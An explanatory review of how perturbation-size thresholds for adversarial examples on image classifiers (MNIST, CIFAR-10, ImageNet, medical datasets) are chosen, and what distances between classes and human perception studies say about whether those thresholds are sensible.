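The clearest argument for a particular threshold is for MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25. They explained in a footnote that each pixel of a digit is roughly either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. They added that people can read images perturbed this much without difficulty.

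The same reasoning can extend to a threshold of 0.3, because a black pixel then rises to at most 0.3 and a white one falls no lower than 0.7, so ink and background remain distinct. It does not apply to photographs, where intermediate values carry much of the information.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues that a classifier should ignore changes too fine for an 8-bit file to record, which supports a threshold of about one grey level. The paper's best-known ImageNet example used ε = 0.007, which matches one grey level on the scale of the network it attacked. This argument doesn't justify the usual thresholds today, which are about four grey levels for ImageNet and eight for CIFAR-10.

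*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls even the choice of the l-infinity norm "reasonable but arbitrary". It points out that the size of a perturbation to a human observer also depends on how many pixels change.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defended l-infinity on different grounds. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s. Under the l1 norm, the closest pair was a 7 and a 9. Their l2 distance was only 3.21, but their l-infinity distance was 0.996, almost the maximum.

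Suppose someone fades an image of a digit by raising every black pixel by 0.3 and lowering every white one by 0.3. The digit is still easy to read, but the perturbation has an l2 norm of about 8.4. An l2 threshold large enough to allow this fading would also let an attacker turn a 7 into a 9, while an l-infinity threshold of 0.3 allows the fading but prevents that change. Goodfellow concedes that uniform noise is an example that suits l-infinity, and that l0 and l1 can do better on other examples.

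Few papers justify measuring perturbations with pixel p-norms. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that measured attacks this way, each with more than 100 citations. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Half used the norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

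### Distances between images of different classes

A threshold is too large if it lets an attacker change what an image really shows. In the extreme case, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to dismiss an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at an l-infinity threshold of 0.7.

The distances between images of different classes set a tighter limit. Risse and colleagues measured how far images are from the nearest image of another class, using 10,000 images from most datasets and 98,139 from TinyImageNet. The table gives the smallest distances they found, on the scale from 0 to 1, and half of each.

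| Dataset | Smallest l-infinity distance | Half of it, grey levels | Smallest l2 distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 | 3.03 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 | 3.61 | 1.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.27 | 34 | 5.24 | 2.6 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Half the distance matters because the average of two images lies that far from each. In the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels, values differ by at most 0.27, so their value-by-value average differs from each image by at most 0.135, or about 34 grey levels. At a threshold of 34.4/255, an attacker could reach this average from either image. The classifier has to give the average a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two images, so no classifier can be robust on both.

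Risse and colleagues place the conflict for CIFAR-10 at about 0.25, the size at which a perturbation can turn one image completely into another. The averaged picture shows that the conflict begins at about half that size.

For CIFAR-10, 8/255 is less than a quarter of the limit. For the traffic signs, which are colour pictures of the same size, it is just under the limit. The published distance of 0.07 is rounded, so the true limit could be anywhere from 8.3 to 9.6 grey levels. The usual CIFAR-10 threshold in l2, 0.5, exceeds the traffic-sign limit of 0.45. Two pictures that differ by at most 0.07 in every value must look much alike, probably because both are very dark.

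These limits are a poor guide to how high robust accuracy can go. Each one comes from the closest pair in the dataset, and one conflicting pair among 10,000 images lowers a classifier's robust accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The most isolated CIFAR-10 image was 0.70 from the nearest image of another class, so a threshold that is too large for one image may be smaller than necessary for another. However, searching more images could lower the limits but not raise them.

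Fawzi and colleagues had proved a related limit for simple classifiers in the l2 norm. If the average images of two classes are close together, no accurate linear classifier can have a large average minimal distance. For quadratic classifiers, which can also use products of pairs of pixel values, the limit depends on how much those products differ between the two classes. Both results support Risse and colleagues' advice to set thresholds separately for each dataset.

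### Images that people misread

An altered image can stop looking like its class long before it has changed enough to match a real image of another class. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this with 399 people in the United States. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images.

The researchers ran separate studies for l0, l2 and l-infinity, each with three groups of participants. The first group saw the original images. The second saw versions altered to fool a network while still looking like the originals. The third saw versions with changes of about the same size, meant to mislead people as well. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

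| Size of the changes | Participants | Originals | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, the two changes are almost the same size in the stated norm, yet people read one altered version much better than the other. The clearest example is the digits, which a member of the team edited by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. People were about as confident in their wrong answers as other participants were in their right ones, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, compared with up to 4.47 in the other groups.

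The CIFAR-10 perturbations were much larger than usual. An l2 norm of 6 is 12 times the common threshold, and 0.1 in l-infinity is 25.5 grey levels, about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no published upper limit for an l2 change that people cannot see, so they chose 6 by trial. They accept that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Their results therefore show that limiting the norm can fail to preserve an image's label, but they don't show that this happens at 8/255.

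The distance between classes is a poor guide to a safe threshold. A perturbation of 0.1 is within the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.135, yet it reduced people's accuracy to 36%.

A limit on the norm can also exclude changes that make little difference to a viewer. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10-sized pictures that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. Each still looked like its original, but the l2 distances were at least 15.83 and the l-infinity distances at least 0.87. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

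### Misread images at 8/255

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at the usual threshold. Its accuracy under attack, 73.71%, was the top score in RobustBench's l-infinity table in May 2026.

Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can label images, then labelled the 2,629 images before and after the attack. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each labeller's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Based on these labels, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that the original label was no longer a fair standard.

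Those 727 images are 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the test set. Leaving them out would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The higher figure is probably too generous, because AutoAttack keeps only one altered version of each image, and another version within 8/255 might fool the network and still be clear to a person.

The study puts average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the ceiling on robust accuracy that it extrapolates from a series of training runs. Because it tested so few people, the exact figure deserves little weight. But if even a few per cent of images become ambiguous at 8/255, a perfect score at that threshold is not a sensible target, and the criterion that the true label should never change is not always met. Small leads at the top of a leaderboard also become harder to interpret, because the networks may differ partly in how they label images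 that people can't agree on.

### Changes that people notice

A picture can keep its label even when the alteration is obvious. To test whether any norm measures visibility, Sen and colleagues asked people to strengthen a change one step at a time until they could just see it. The study used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten patterns of change for each. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

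If visibility depended only on a norm, every pattern on a given photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm. The medians were far apart:

- On the cat, people noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 grey levels, and a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at 12. These are l-infinity norms.
- On the macaw, they noticed an adversarial pattern at an l2 norm of 4.1. When every value in the picture moved by the same amount towards the middle of its range, they noticed only at 17.3.
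- On the cat again, they noticed changes to 288 red values at 62 grey levels when the values were scattered and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

The comparison involving the eyes rules out every lp norm as a measure of visibility. Both patterns change 288 values by equal amounts, so at any given strength they have the same lp norm for every p. People look at eyes, and no lp norm accounts for that. Many participants also failed to notice when a single red value changed by 128 grey levels, an l-infinity norm of 0.5.

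In the panda picture, people typically noticed a change to the central square at 6 grey levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At a threshold of 8/255, a typical viewer would therefore see the change to the square but miss the change to the whole picture. Both levels are above the ImageNet threshold of 4/255. The adversarial pattern on the macaw, at 4.1, was also slightly above the ImageNet l2 threshold of 3.0.

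These figures come from only three photographs, and participants could look at the original again at any time. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably become suspicious only if the change were larger.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the l3 norm came closest to people's judgements, though it still varied widely between patterns. Three popular alternatives fitted worse: earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution of values into another; structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality; and distances between a network's internal features. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, two photographs of different animals had a higher structural similarity (0.89 out of 1) than one of the photographs and a noisy copy of it (0.77).

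### Whether people make the same mistakes as networks

Some psychologists have asked whether adversarial images affect people and networks alike. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could reliably predict the label a machine would give to many kinds of image, including handwritten digits, photographs and patterns like television static.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement means, attributing much of it to educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, when participants had only a few labels to choose from. Five further experiments varied the images, the available labels and other details. Once the researchers had controlled for these, agreement fell nearly to chance.

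Predicting a machine's answer is a different task from seeing the picture that way. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that even subtle perturbations made for networks can influence what people perceive. A perturbation may therefore affect viewers even when they would dismiss it as a flaw in the image. None of this work gives a threshold below which people are unaffected.

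### The case for norms as a necessary test

Researchers who use lp norms generally do not defend them as models of vision. Carlini and colleagues call tests with these norms "highly limited" and accept that passing one does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend the tests on the grounds that a model that fails under small lp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, because a real attacker usually has more freedom. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small lp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

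This answers most of Sen and colleagues' objection. A classifier should label a panda correctly even if a viewer can see that the picture has been altered, so a necessary test can include visible changes. It can also leave out harmless changes, such as small rotations, as long as nobody treats passing the test as proof of general robustness.

This defence is a weaker answer to the evidence on misread images. Failing a test is a fault only if the right answer is still clear, and at a threshold of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, people often couldn't identify it either. The defence therefore depends on a small threshold. At 8/255 it seems to work for most images, judging by the 727 invalid ones, but it weakens as the threshold rises.

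A fixed threshold also makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, which Carlini and colleagues argue it has to be. A single counterexample for an image the claim covers refutes "robust up to 8/255 in l-infinity", while "robust to small changes" is too vague to refute. This use does not depend on perception, so an arbitrary number works as well as any other, provided everyone uses the same one.

How much the human evidence matters depends on the reason for testing. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons: to resist an attacker, to find a system's worst case, and to compare machines with people. Comparing machines with people requires human results at the same threshold, which are scarce. For some attackers, similarity doesn't matter. A malicious program, for example, has to keep working but doesn't have to pass for the original.

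### Thresholds in recent work

The usual thresholds are now also used on types of images they were not chosen for. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses 4/255 on five sets of medical images, including scans, X-rays and tissue samples, to find out how much networks rely on patterns that small perturbations can switch from one class to another.

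Mouton and colleagues justify 4/255 as a common choice for images and cite RobustBench. But RobustBench uses that value for ImageNet. Their medical images were 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also say that their altered images would look unchanged to a trained radiologist, but they don't report a test of this.

The same threshold affected the five datasets very differently. The table gives the adversarially trained networks' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on each class.

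| Dataset | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack at 4/255 | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.08% | 57.45% | 18.6 |
| OctMNIST | 72.60% | 59.00% | 13.6 |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75% | 64.79% | 10.0 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68% | 73.85% | 9.8 |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71% | 67.88% | 5.8 |

The drop for PathMNIST is more than three times that for OrganSMNIST. The PathMNIST network may be more fragile, or a change of four grey levels may remove more of what distinguishes one tissue from another. We can't tell which without distances between classes or specialists' readings of the images.

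Mouton and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the threshold by training the networks again at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Networks that learned only from the fragile patterns improved a little on some datasets and got worse on others, but stayed well above chance. The overall trends were the same. This is a useful check on the paper's main argument, but it compares accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't show how robust the networks are at 8/255.

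Other recent papers use much smaller or larger perturbations. Huang and colleagues used an l2 threshold of 0.25 for their vision encoders, a twelfth of the usual ImageNet value, while *SDM* uses l-infinity thresholds of up to 24/255. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 24/255, or 0.094, would be close to the 0.1 at which Sharif and colleagues' participants misread many of the altered images. Success rates at such large thresholds may include some images that no longer clearly match their labels.
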